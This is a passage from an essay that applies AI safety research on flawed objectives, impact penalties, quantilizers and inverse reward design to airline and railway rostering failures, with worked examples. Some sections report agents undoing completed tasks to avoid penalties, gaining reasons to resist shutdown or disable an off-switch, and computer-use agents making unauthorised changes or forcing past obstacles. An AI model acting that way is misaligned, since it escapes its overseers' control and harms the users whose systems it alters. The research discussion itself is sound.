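Misjudging the value of reserves does much less harm when each added reserve counts for less than the one before. If the objective is x + 4√y, which gives reserves half their true weight, the program keeps four of them and the true value is 112, only 4 below the best plan. Leaving reserves out puts it 16 below. A rough estimate of what spare crew is worth can therefore prevent most of the loss, as long as the first few count for more than the rest.

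Cross and colleagues also give a railway example, in which a program controls two switches at a junction. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. Suppose the program's objective has the first three values right but gives the collision a value of 1. The objective would pass a test that allows one disagreement in four, and the program would crash the trains. Each added switch makes this harder to prevent, because it doubles the number of settings and a single wrong value can cause a crash.

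Uber's pricing rule was similarly acceptable in most situations and badly wrong in a rare one. But the program could not cause a siege, so the error did no harm until someone else caused one. The railway program would seek out the one setting where its objective was wrong. Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist, and say they don't know how likely training is to produce one.

### How much optimisation is too much

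An imperfect measure can be useful even when a program optimizes it very strongly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing M too strongly is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The outcome depends on how common very large errors are.

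Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They also added a benign case, in which the measure becomes less informative but the goal keeps improving. This happens if G and ξ both follow bell curves centred on zero and G varies more. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is then roughly

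> m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, four-fifths of the measured score is real. But in an example where enormous errors are more common and tend to occur when G is low, choosing options with ever higher scores drives the average goal towards its minimum.

For a crew roster, M could be the apparent saving and ξ the part of it that a disruption would wipe out. IndiGo's collapse in December suggests that a few of these errors are very large, which is the dangerous case. But we can't infer from one collapse how such errors are distributed across thousands of possible rosters.

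In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider much more capable systems and prove that, under certain conditions, designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make a fixed objective safe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and a limited amount of optimisation can do better than either. In the airline example, the best stopping point is 16 reserve crews, but nothing in the program's objective indicates this.

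The paper's main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but even the relaxed version describes crew scheduling poorly. If a depot's crews hate one repetitive roster, they will probably hate the next, so planners can learn a lot from a few complaints.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, separates catastrophes from ordinary harm. It places an outcome between the value if nobody deploys the system and the value of a world arranged without regard to human preferences. If these are 112 and 0 for the airline, a plan with no reserves, worth 100, is about 11% of the way from the first to the second. The transport failures hurt many people, but the companies kept most of what they had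 built and were usually running again within days or weeks. These failures are therefore useful evidence of how omissions cause harm, but weak evidence about catastrophes.

### Did managers or software cause these failures?

One could object that this theory is irrelevant because managers caused the failures. They decided how many pilots to employ, how much gate staff could offer and whether to postpone a schedule crews had rejected. IndiGo changed its leadership after the collapse, and The Week reports that its new chief executive is Willie Walsh, a former head of the airline trade association IATA. Some of the blame extends beyond the companies. CNA's *India's aviation boom faces turbulence amid safety concerns* (2026) says the crises at IndiGo and Air India also exposed regulatory shortcomings.

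The objection is most convincing where somebody had already identified what was missing. The theorem assumes a designer who can't list everything that matters, but Southwest, Netherlands Railways and IndiGo all had warning long before their failures. They needed managers who would act on a known problem more than they needed a method for finding unknown ones.

The theory is still compatible with blaming people. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot follows its instructions exactly, and the fault lies in them. They compare such instructions with incomplete contracts in economics, which leave things out because of mistakes, the effort of drafting or the difficulty of enforcement. The disagreement is about whether optimisation made the managers' omissions more harmful.

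The Dutch railway provides the best evidence that automation can make a gap in the rules more damaging. When planners adapted old schedules by hand, they preserved things crews liked that no rule protected. A program that redesigned everything could remove those things, even if managers were no more careless than before.

Optimisation can also mislead managers, because the figures they watch may keep improving while the airline loses value. A manager who sees utilisation improve every month has some reason to dismiss a warning from the union. This doesn't excuse the manager, but a successor with the same figures may well make the same mistake.

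I find this reply convincing for IndiGo and Netherlands Railways, but not for every case.

At United and in the Sydney siege, people made the decisive choices knowing the facts, and a less powerful program would have changed little. At Southwest, the main problems were late cancellations and false records. After IndiGo's collapse, India's regulator acted on both explanations by penalising the managers and starting regular checks of airlines' crew buffers. The checks give airlines a reason to keep spare crew, whoever is in charge.

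## What impact measures would have caught

IndiGo's rostering program had the data to show that its plans left no spare crews, but its objective put no value on them. An impact measure would have charged for that loss even if nobody had thought to mention spare crews. It compares the state a system brings about with a baseline and subtracts the difference from the objective:

> score = task reward − λ × change from the baseline

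The task reward is the stated objective, such as money saved. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much reward the system must gain to justify a given amount of change. A designer has to choose the weight, the baseline, and how to measure change.

A strict ban on irreversible changes would be simpler than a penalty, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that it would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, the robot can break the eggs, because the omelette is worth the penalty, and still walk around a vase when knocking it over would save only a second or two.

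### Three baselines

The *starting state*, the obvious baseline, works badly when the world changes by itself. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. Eating is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the plate off the belt to prevent it. Airline crews use up their legal duty hours as the day goes on, and a recovery system with this baseline could reduce its penalty by keeping them from working.

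A second baseline is the world as it would be if the system had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But if the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in that world. This is called *offsetting*. An airline's program could likewise earn its reward for finding stranded passengers a flight and then take them off it.

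The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It penalizes each action only once, which removes the incentive to undo a rescue. To detect delayed harm, such as a vase that will fall off the belt in a minute, the system also has to simulate what happens next.

Even with simulation, the stepwise baseline can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. An airline that lends a reserve crew to another city has the same problem if its program receives the penalty for the loan at the start and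 gains nothing by bringing the crew back.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the never-acted baseline in 2020 and proposed to prevent bad offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and that many tasks have no clear end. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

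### From reachable states to attainable goals

The simplest measure of change is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But once an agent has broken one vase, it can't return at all, and breaking another 99 costs it nothing more. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

> change = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

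R(x, s) measures how easily the agent could get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s and 0 if it can never get there. In a predictable world, it is γᴺ for a state N steps away, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. The "max" means only losses of reachability count.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures impact using goals instead of states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the agent a list of N auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still earn towards that goal after taking action a in state s. ∅ means doing nothing.

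> penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|
>
> scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_N(s, ∅)
>
> AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary goals. Without the division, scoring every goal out of 100 instead of 10 would multiply the penalty by ten. The division also gives λ a plain meaning, since λ is then exactly the penalty for an action that makes every auxiliary goal impossible.

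The method assumes that the designers will discover the right objective later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) treats this as a game in which a person tells the agent its true goal only after the agent has begun to act. An agent that can still achieve many different goals can probably achieve the right one too. The change in India's duty rules was close to a real instance of this game, because airlines had to adapt their old rosters to a new requirement.

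AUP's penalty uses absolute values, so it penalises gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues designed it this way to discourage an agent from disabling its own off-switch. An agent can achieve nothing once someone has switched it off, so disabling the switch improves its prospects for almost every goal. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise this. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that penalising every difference can also hinder changes people want.

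### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with one opportunity for a side effect. The agent trained for 6,000 rounds, exploring at random for the first 4,000. It had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67. The table shows which versions avoided each side effect. Every version except the one with no penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

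| Version | Crate stuck in a corner | Collision with a person | Off-switch disabled | Rescue undone | Pallet kept from a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
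| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests because it compared outcomes with a world in which the agent had never acted, and because it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used the design choices of attainable utility preservation (AUP). A version of AUP that learned without planning ahead failed the off-switch test because it missed the delayed effect.

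Five random goals were enough to discourage side effects, which Turner and colleagues took as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. If these abilities were unrelated, it should take an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't have side effects". When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the target ended the round and with it every auxiliary goal, so finishing brought a reward of 1 and a larger penalty of λ.

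In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from the gridworlds, which had dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that weren't part of its reward. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images the agent collected while moving at random.

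| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns (easy) | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a goal that nobody chose for its relevance. A simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, protected the green cells better in two of the three worlds without random growth. In the world with random growth, which is the kind of world airlines work in, the simpler penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward.

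However, the agents were tested in the same worlds they had trained in, and side effects tended to rise as the number of worlds grew. At high penalty weights, the AUP agent stopped moving.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three weaknesses of AUP. It requires knowing the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose the penalty weight, and it doesn't guarantee any limit on how often harm will occur. They tested a fixed weight in a grid that filled with animals in summer and emptied in winter. In winter, the AUP agent stood still for up to 33 steps and visited 19 squares. An agent that adjusted its weight after observed failures visited 36 squares but harmed more animals (55 against 19). In summer, the fixed-weight agent waited more and caused more harm than the adjusting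 agent. An airline that set one weight for the whole year could expect similar trouble at an airport with a fog season.

Most other recent work concerns language-model agents that operate software for people. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 forced their way past obstacles in long computer tasks, in one case by filling a disk. The problem depends on the setting. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found few unrequested changes in tasks confined to one business platform, but notes that they could matter more where one change triggers others. Changes to crew schedules clearly do trigger others.

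A penalty can reduce such harm, though it makes agents somewhat less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. An explicit penalty for that damage cut the share of harmful outcomes from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours designed as traps. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

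Other researchers label an agent's tools with their effects, so that nobody has to estimate those effects from a model of the world. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts tools into four types. A *pure* tool only calculates, a *read* tool looks something up, a *write* tool makes a change that the agent can correct later, and a *destructive* tool does something the agent can't take back. Each tool also has a *footprint*, a list of the records it reads and changes. Sending an email is destructive because people will have read it. By the same logic, editing a draft roster is a write, while publishing the roster is destructive because crews start planning around it.

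Training on such tools raised one small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of tasks and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had never seen. The habit of asking before a destructive action only partly carried over to the new tools.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a program that scores an action's reversibility before an agent takes it. An action the agent can undo exactly keeps its full score. An action it can only compensate for loses points in proportion to what remains lost, and an action that uses something up scores zero.

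Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, assigned 536 tools to five classes of reversibility. Their ratings are still drafts, and when one of the two reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 stayed the same. Their experiments on files are more convincing. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original but also erased whatever someone else had written since. American Airlines had a similar problem in July 2022, when it restored trips that its system had already let pilots drop.

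None of these tests used an airline or railway schedule; the closest was an office calendar. One obstacle is size, because relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, and an airline with 100 crews that could each be in any of ten cities has 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements of crews alone. AUP doesn't compare pairs of states, but it doesn't fit easily into a program like the Dutch railway's TURNI, which builds a schedule from duties that each have their own cost, because the ability to cover a sick pilot depends on the whole roster. A planner could still use AUP to choose among a few finished rosters.

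### Two rosters and a weight

Suppose an airline's program has produced two new rosters, and doing nothing means keeping last month's. Compared with last month's, the tight roster would save $70,000 a week and the one with reserves would save $35,000. The auxiliary goals are to cover for a sick pilot, to absorb a late aircraft and to meet a stricter duty rule. The airline simulates many days and records how often each roster would achieve each goal.

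| | Last month's roster | Tight roster | Roster with reserves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly saving | $0 | $70,000 | $35,000 |
| Cover a sick pilot | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Absorb a late aircraft | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Meet a stricter duty rule | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Penalty ÷ scale | 0 | 0.667 | 0.083 |

The scale is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7, or 2.4. The tight roster scores 70,000 − 0.667λ and the roster with reserves scores 35,000 − 0.083λ. They are equal when

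> λ = 35,000 ÷ (0.667 − 0.083) = $60,000

Below $60,000, the program picks the tight roster. Between $60,000 and $420,000, it picks the roster with reserves. Above $420,000, even the small penalty on the roster with reserves exceeds its saving, so the program keeps last month's roster and saves nothing. Half of that small penalty comes from an improved ability to meet a stricter duty rule. If only losses counted, the thresholds would be $56,000 and $840,000.

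Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that the designer misses it. Here the range's upper limit is seven times its lower limit, so repeatedly halving the weight would reach a value inside it. But the designer would know where to stop only by examining the rosters, and would then notice the missing reserves anyway.

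The stepwise baseline creates another problem because it penalizes the change of roster once, while the saving comes every week. If the program counts a year of savings, the weight needed to make it give up the tight roster is 52 times as high, or $3.12 million. The airline's lost ability also becomes part of the next baseline, so nothing pushes the program to restore it. A never-acted baseline would repeat the penalty every week, but it would compare each new roster with an old one that fits the timetable less and less well.

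### The measure applied to each case

The verdicts below assume AUP with a stepwise baseline, a sensible weight, and auxiliary goals a planner might have chosen without knowing what would go wrong. The measure can use only the information and prediction rules the company's system had at the time.

| Case | Loss that the measure could have registered | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American, 2017 | None, because the data showed ample staffing | Missed |
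| American, 2022 | Fewer pilots to cover July flights | Probably caught |
| Southwest | Few real ones, because its records put crews in the wrong cities | Missed |
| IndiGo | Less ability to cover absence, delay or a new rule | Caught |
| United | Four passengers who can't arrive that evening | Partly caught, at the expense of another flight |
| Netherlands Railways | Fewer lines that each depot's crews can work | Partly caught |
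| Flexi-fare | None | Missed |
| Spiral-down | None | Missed |
| Uber, Sydney siege | Fewer people who can afford a ride home | Partly caught, at a cost on ordinary busy nights |
| Uber's drivers | None that it could tell from a real shortage | Missed |

IndiGo is the case where an impact measure would most clearly have worked, because it closely resembles the roster example. A program that penalized lost ability would have penalized the tight rosters heavily, months before the night rules took effect. IndiGo's managers would still have had to accept a weight high enough to change the rosters, and they were trying to get as much work as possible out of each crew.

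AUP could also have maintained a minimum reserve of pilots at American without an explicit rule. Suppose that approving a pilot's request is worth 1 and that the only auxiliary goal is to have spare pilots. With s spare pilots, one more approval uses up 1/s of the reserve and incurs a penalty of λ/s. If λ is 20, the program stops approving requests when 20 spare pilots remain. In 2022 this would have been a second check, provided the staffing data were right and the bug didn't disable it too.

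In the Dutch case, what an impact measure would have caught depends on which of the crews' complaints is considered. The Church Circles removed much of the old flexibility in who could work where, so a measure with an auxiliary goal such as replacing an absent conductor from another depot would have penalised them. This would have protected variety in the crews' work even if nobody had specified it as a goal. The railway's model had no data on aggression, but a plan that kept many depots on each line would have spread exposure to it as well. Once the Church Circles were in force, however, the same measure would have penalised Sharing Sweet and Sour for restoring the flexibility.

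### Missing and false information

Most of the misses occur because AUP uses the system's own world model to calculate what is attainable. Indian Railways' flexi-fare rule could not predict that a passenger would fly instead, and its fare increases followed a fixed list, so a penalty had no choice of actions to influence. Uber's program treated every driver shortage as genuine. A penalty on high fares would have acted as a cap, which can make going offline more profitable for drivers.

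In the spiral-down example, the airline believed that demand for expensive tickets was fixed, so selling more cheap ones did not seem to reduce what it could do later. Measuring impact against a fixed baseline of the first flight's 64 protected seats would have slowed the decline, but only by accident, because it would have slowed a necessary change just as much. Eijken raises this objection to never changing the protection level.

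False data can be worse than missing data. In the earlier example of pilots' requests, the airline had 40 spare pilots, but its data showed 90. With a weight of 20, the program would approve 70 drops, leaving the airline 30 pilots short. Southwest's false records would also have made some penalties too high. If the record puts a first officer in Oakland when she is in Denver, assigning a reserve to her Oakland flight seems to waste the reserve, so the measure would penalize a repair that the airline needed.

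*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) partly addresses this problem by adapting attainable utility preservation (AUP) to cases where the system is uncertain about the current state. It compares the expected value of each auxiliary goal before and after an action, using probabilities instead of assuming a single state. An airline that was only 60% sure a crew was at a given airport would count it as six-tenths of a crew there. The method is still theoretical, and it helps only if the system has accurate estimates of its own uncertainty, which Southwest's program lacked.

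### Repairs and the harm of doing nothing

Even with perfect records, AUP could have discouraged Southwest's reset. Suppose the airline could fly 30% of its normal schedule the following week without the reset and 100% with it. AUP divides the gain of 0.7 by the scale of 0.3, so the penalty for the reset is about 2.3λ. The penalty for destroying the airline's ability to fly at all would be only λ. Relative reachability would not penalize the recovery itself, since it ignores gains.

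*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a simulation based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In one version, the vat stood in the agent's way. An agent with no penalty smashed it, freeing the person inside, in 98.7% of rounds. A side-effect penalty based on random goals reduced the rate to 0.3%, and adding a reward for improving the trapped person's situation raised it to 99.8%.

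Supporters of impact measures can fairly reply that a repair is the task itself, so its reward should outweigh the penalty. This works only when the recovery system's objective values restored flights properly, and the penalty was supposed to protect against designers getting the objective wrong.

Using "doing nothing" as the baseline raises a related problem. Lindner and colleagues note that a car on a motorway will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues replied to this kind of concern in 2020 that the baseline describes what happens by default and need not be safe. A bad default outcome isn't a side effect of the agent's actions, because the agent did not cause it. This definition is reasonable for a robot passing through somebody else's kitchen, but it suits an airline less well because passengers hold the airline responsible for what happens when its software does nothing.

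On United flight 3411, doing nothing meant leaving the travelling crew behind, which United expected to disrupt more than 100 passengers on a flight to Newark. If each passenger's arrival is an auxiliary goal, removing four people changes the outcome for those four and for the hundred or so who now get to Newark. AUP penalises all of these changes, about 104 in total, so leaving the crew behind scores better. David Dao would have kept his seat, but the measure would have reached that result by counting the Newark passengers' benefit as harm. It also would not have counted the use of force.

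For Uber, doing nothing presumably means charging the normal fare. An impact measure with an auxiliary goal of getting people home at an affordable price would have detected the fourfold fares during the siege and kept them down. But it would also have kept fares down every New Year's Eve, when most people who request a ride at the normal fare may not get one, as the 2015 outage showed.

### Choosing the auxiliary goals

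One objection to the roster example is that its three goals already specify the side effects. A planner who can list sickness, late aircraft and stricter rules can require reserves for them, and a rule that keeps 3% of crews in reserve is easier to understand and audit than a weight of $60,000. Lindner and colleagues make this argument more generally. They imagine a chemical plant whose program is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The program may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. To prevent this, the designers have to say which kinds of change are bad.

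The experiments with random goals are the best reply. Nobody told the SafeLife agent about green cells, yet it disturbed far fewer of them on most tasks. An impact measure based on random goals might protect spare crews in the same way, because they help with almost anything an airline could want to do. Suppose each random goal requires a free crew at one of ten bases. A roster with reserves at eight bases can achieve 80% of such goals, and one with reserves at a single base only 10%. The measure would then favour the first roster, even if no planner had thought of sickness or storms.

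This reply is fairly persuasive for slack, although it would need testing on real rosters. In SafeLife, using four or eight random goals did not improve results steadily, as adding goals had in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why. The objection still holds for harms that depend on how people feel. Random goals only combine what the model already contains, and no combination of trains, depots and duty times would have revealed that the line through Zoetermeer frightened conductors.

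## What conservative agents would have done

If planners at Netherlands Railways had asked conductors in The Hague before giving them all the work on the line through Zoetermeer, the conductors could have said that the line frightened them. Asking is one way for a system to be cautious when its objective may be incomplete. A conservative agent can also keep to plans that people have used before, avoid situations its designers never considered, or allow for a set number of things to go wrong.

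### Choosing among familiar rosters

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction q of a set of familiar plans, instead of searching all possible plans for the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method in a paper she presented in 2016. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the designer supplies a distribution that could, for example, weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

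Call that probability D(a) for plan a. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards all but the best tenth of the distribution and multiplies the remaining probabilities by ten, so that they add up to 1 again. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If h(a) is the harm that the objective leaves out, and it is never negative, then

> expected harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ sum of D(a) × h(a) ÷ q

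where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a. The right-hand side is the average harm of the familiar plans, divided by q. Nobody has to know what the harm is, but somebody does need a rough idea of how much of it the old plans caused.

Suppose an airline could reuse any of 100 past rosters, all equally likely. Compared with a standard roster, the first saves $500 a week, the second $1,000, the third $1,500, and so on up to $50,000. Their hidden harm, from disruption and tired crews, averages $1,000 a week.

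| Rosters the program picks from | Average saving | Most hidden harm to expect | Guaranteed net saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | $25,250 | $1,000 | $24,250 |
| Cheapest 50 | $37,750 | $2,000 | $35,750 |
| Cheapest 20 | $45,250 | $5,000 | $40,250 |
| Cheapest 10 | $47,750 | $10,000 | $37,750 |
| The cheapest | $50,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |

The guarantee is best at 20. Picking the cheapest roster is risky because that one roster could account for all the harm among the 100. The tight roster from the earlier impact-measure example saved $70,000, but no planner had used it before, so a quantilizer would never choose it. The airline would give up $24,750 a week in expected savings for this protection.

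The guarantee holds only if the objective leaves out mainly harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that it disappears if the objective may also leave out unlimited benefits, because a few past plans with large hidden benefits could then offset terrible ones in the average. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed objectives. In one, the objective rewarded a hopping figure for leaning forward, and an agent that fully optimised this fell over. Quantilizers beat the full optimiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping game but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These results are decent evidence against full optimisation, but they don't settle whether an airline would do better with a quantilizer than by copying its planners.

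Repeated choices are another weakness. If a program picks from the cheapest tenth every month, a particular pair of rosters for two consecutive months can become 100 times as likely as it was among human planners, and a sequence of 12 a trillion times. This matters a lot if crews can tolerate one tight month but not a year of them, though not if each month's harm simply adds to the last, since the total is then still at most ten times the planners' average. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but assumes that the harms from those decisions are independent.

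A railway can't reuse an old roster for a new timetable, so it would need a program that had learned from past rosters how its planners usually build them. Until about 2000, Dutch planners did something similar by hand, adapting each schedule from the one before. A quantilizer based on their work would almost certainly not have produced the Church Circles, but it would also have kept the varied duties that let one late driver delay three trains.

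IndiGo would have gained much less. Its planners already scheduled crews up to the legal limits, so tight rosters were normal. When the night rules changed, the average harm of those rosters rose sharply, so a limit of ten times that average would have offered little protection.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Someone who writes an objective usually has certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built an agent that treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and as very weak evidence about any others. If w is the written objective and w* the intended one, the agent calculates

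> P(w* | w) ∝ P(w | w*) × P(w*)
>
> P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", V is how good the behaviour produced by w is, as judged by w*, in the situations the designer considered, and β is how competent the designer is. If two possible intentions differ only about something that never came up in those situations, the written objective gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

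In the main experiment, a designer with a map of dirt and grass in mind wrote an objective for a robot that had to reach a target. The researchers then put the robot on a map that was 5% lava. A robot that took the objective literally could drive straight through the lava, because the objective didn't penalise it. The conservative agent allowed for the possibility that the designer might have hated lava or might not have minded it, and planned for the worst case, so it generally went round.

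The agent used 50 raw measurements of the terrain to avoid lava, even without a sensor that identified it. It did less well when the designer's objective used labels from a classifier that could identify only dirt, grass and target, which made it harder to work out from the measurements what the designer might have wanted.

The same description fits Uber's surge pricing during the Sydney siege. Suppose its designers had considered concerts and busy evenings but no emergencies. The scores below show how good each fare would be during the siege under three intentions the designers might have had, all of which fit the written rule equally well.

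| Fare | An emergency is like any busy period | High fares in danger do serious harm | Too few cars in danger does serious harm | Worst of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Double | 80 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Fourfold | 100 | −100 | 60 | −100 |

A literal program charges four times the normal fare. A cautious one given only the first two intentions charges the normal fare, whose worst score is 60. If it is also given the third, it doubles the fare. The method would have ruled out the fourfold fare either way, but whether riders paid extra would have depended on which intentions the designers listed.

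The program would first have had to detect that the situation was unfamiliar. It had no data about gunmen, and it would have found nothing unusual if it classified every shortage as a busy period. But a fourfold fare on a Monday morning is rare enough for a program to detect. Unlike an alert, this method would not have relied on Uber's staff, who defended the fares.

The drawback is that an agent like this avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold as well as from lava. If Uber used such an agent, it would keep fares low on the evening of an unannounced street party and leave more people without a car.

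The agent also needs a reference point for what counts as safe. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a robot that is uncertain enough tries to stay there. In tests, the researchers got the best results using behaviour typical of the original map as the reference, but they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

### Asking which changes matter

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to correcting bad objectives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that asks the designer to compare possible objectives, choosing the most informative comparisons. It substantially outperformed the original method in their test environments.

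An agent can also ask about particular changes to the world. In a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), the designer marks some features as uncertain, meaning that people may or may not mind changes to them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) explains that the agent first plans under a fixed assumption about all the uncertain features. In the cautious version, it assumes that it must not change any of them. If that rules out every acceptable plan, it asks about the few features where a wrong guess would matter most.

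A second method, by Saisubramanian and colleagues themselves, collects people's complaints and converts them into a penalty. It then solves

> minimise the penalty, subject to: reward ≥ best possible reward − δ

where δ is the amount of reward the owner will give up. If the cheapest Dutch schedule had 1,000 duties and management accepted 1% more, the program would consider every schedule with up to 1,010 duties and choose the one that crews disliked least. The researchers say the method is unsuitable for safety-critical harms, because the task comes first and the penalty can use only what δ allows.

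The Dutch railway's staff conferences were a human version of this, and the budget limited what the crews could get. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback can be expensive, late or biased, and that people and programs may describe the world differently. The railway dealt with the last problem by having specialists translate the crews' preferences for its scheduling program.

A querying program could have checked with people much earlier whether The Hague's crews should do all the work on the Zoetermeer line. The scheduling program's data on trips and depots was enough to identify the change, without any information about aggression. The conductors would have given the reason for saying no. Querying therefore has an advantage over impact measures, which can only use concerns already represented in the model.

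Questions about one feature at a time would have missed some of what the conferences found, because the conferences showed people whole schedules. A conductor might agree to lose any one of ten routes and still strike over a schedule that takes away eight. It also matters who answers, since the managers and union leaders had both approved the Church Circles, and IndiGo's managers would presumably have approved its rosters too.

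### Paying for a set number of surprises

Airlines can protect themselves against trouble they already know about without asking anybody. *Robust optimisation* looks for a plan that still works when some of its numbers turn out badly. Guarding against every number being as bad as possible usually makes the plan far too expensive. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim instead let the planner choose how many bad surprises to guard against, a number they write as Γ (gamma). For the length of a crew's duty, the constraint becomes

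> normal length + the Γ largest possible delays ≤ legal limit

If the flights in a duty could be late by 60, 45, 30, 20 and 10 minutes, a planner who sets Γ to 2 leaves 105 minutes free, while full protection would take 165. Operations researchers have applied such methods to airline and railway planning, where the constraint fits easily into models like the three-flight example.

The same idea gives a price for reserve crews. Suppose an airline needs 100 crews a day, and each crew costs $2,000 a day and is unavailable 3% of the time, independently of the others.

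| Absences the airline guards against (Γ) | Crews scheduled | Days a year with too few crews | Extra cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 348 | $0 |
| 3 | 103 | 136 | $2.19 million |
| 5 | 105 | 35 | $3.65 million |
| 8 | 108 | 2 | $5.84 million |

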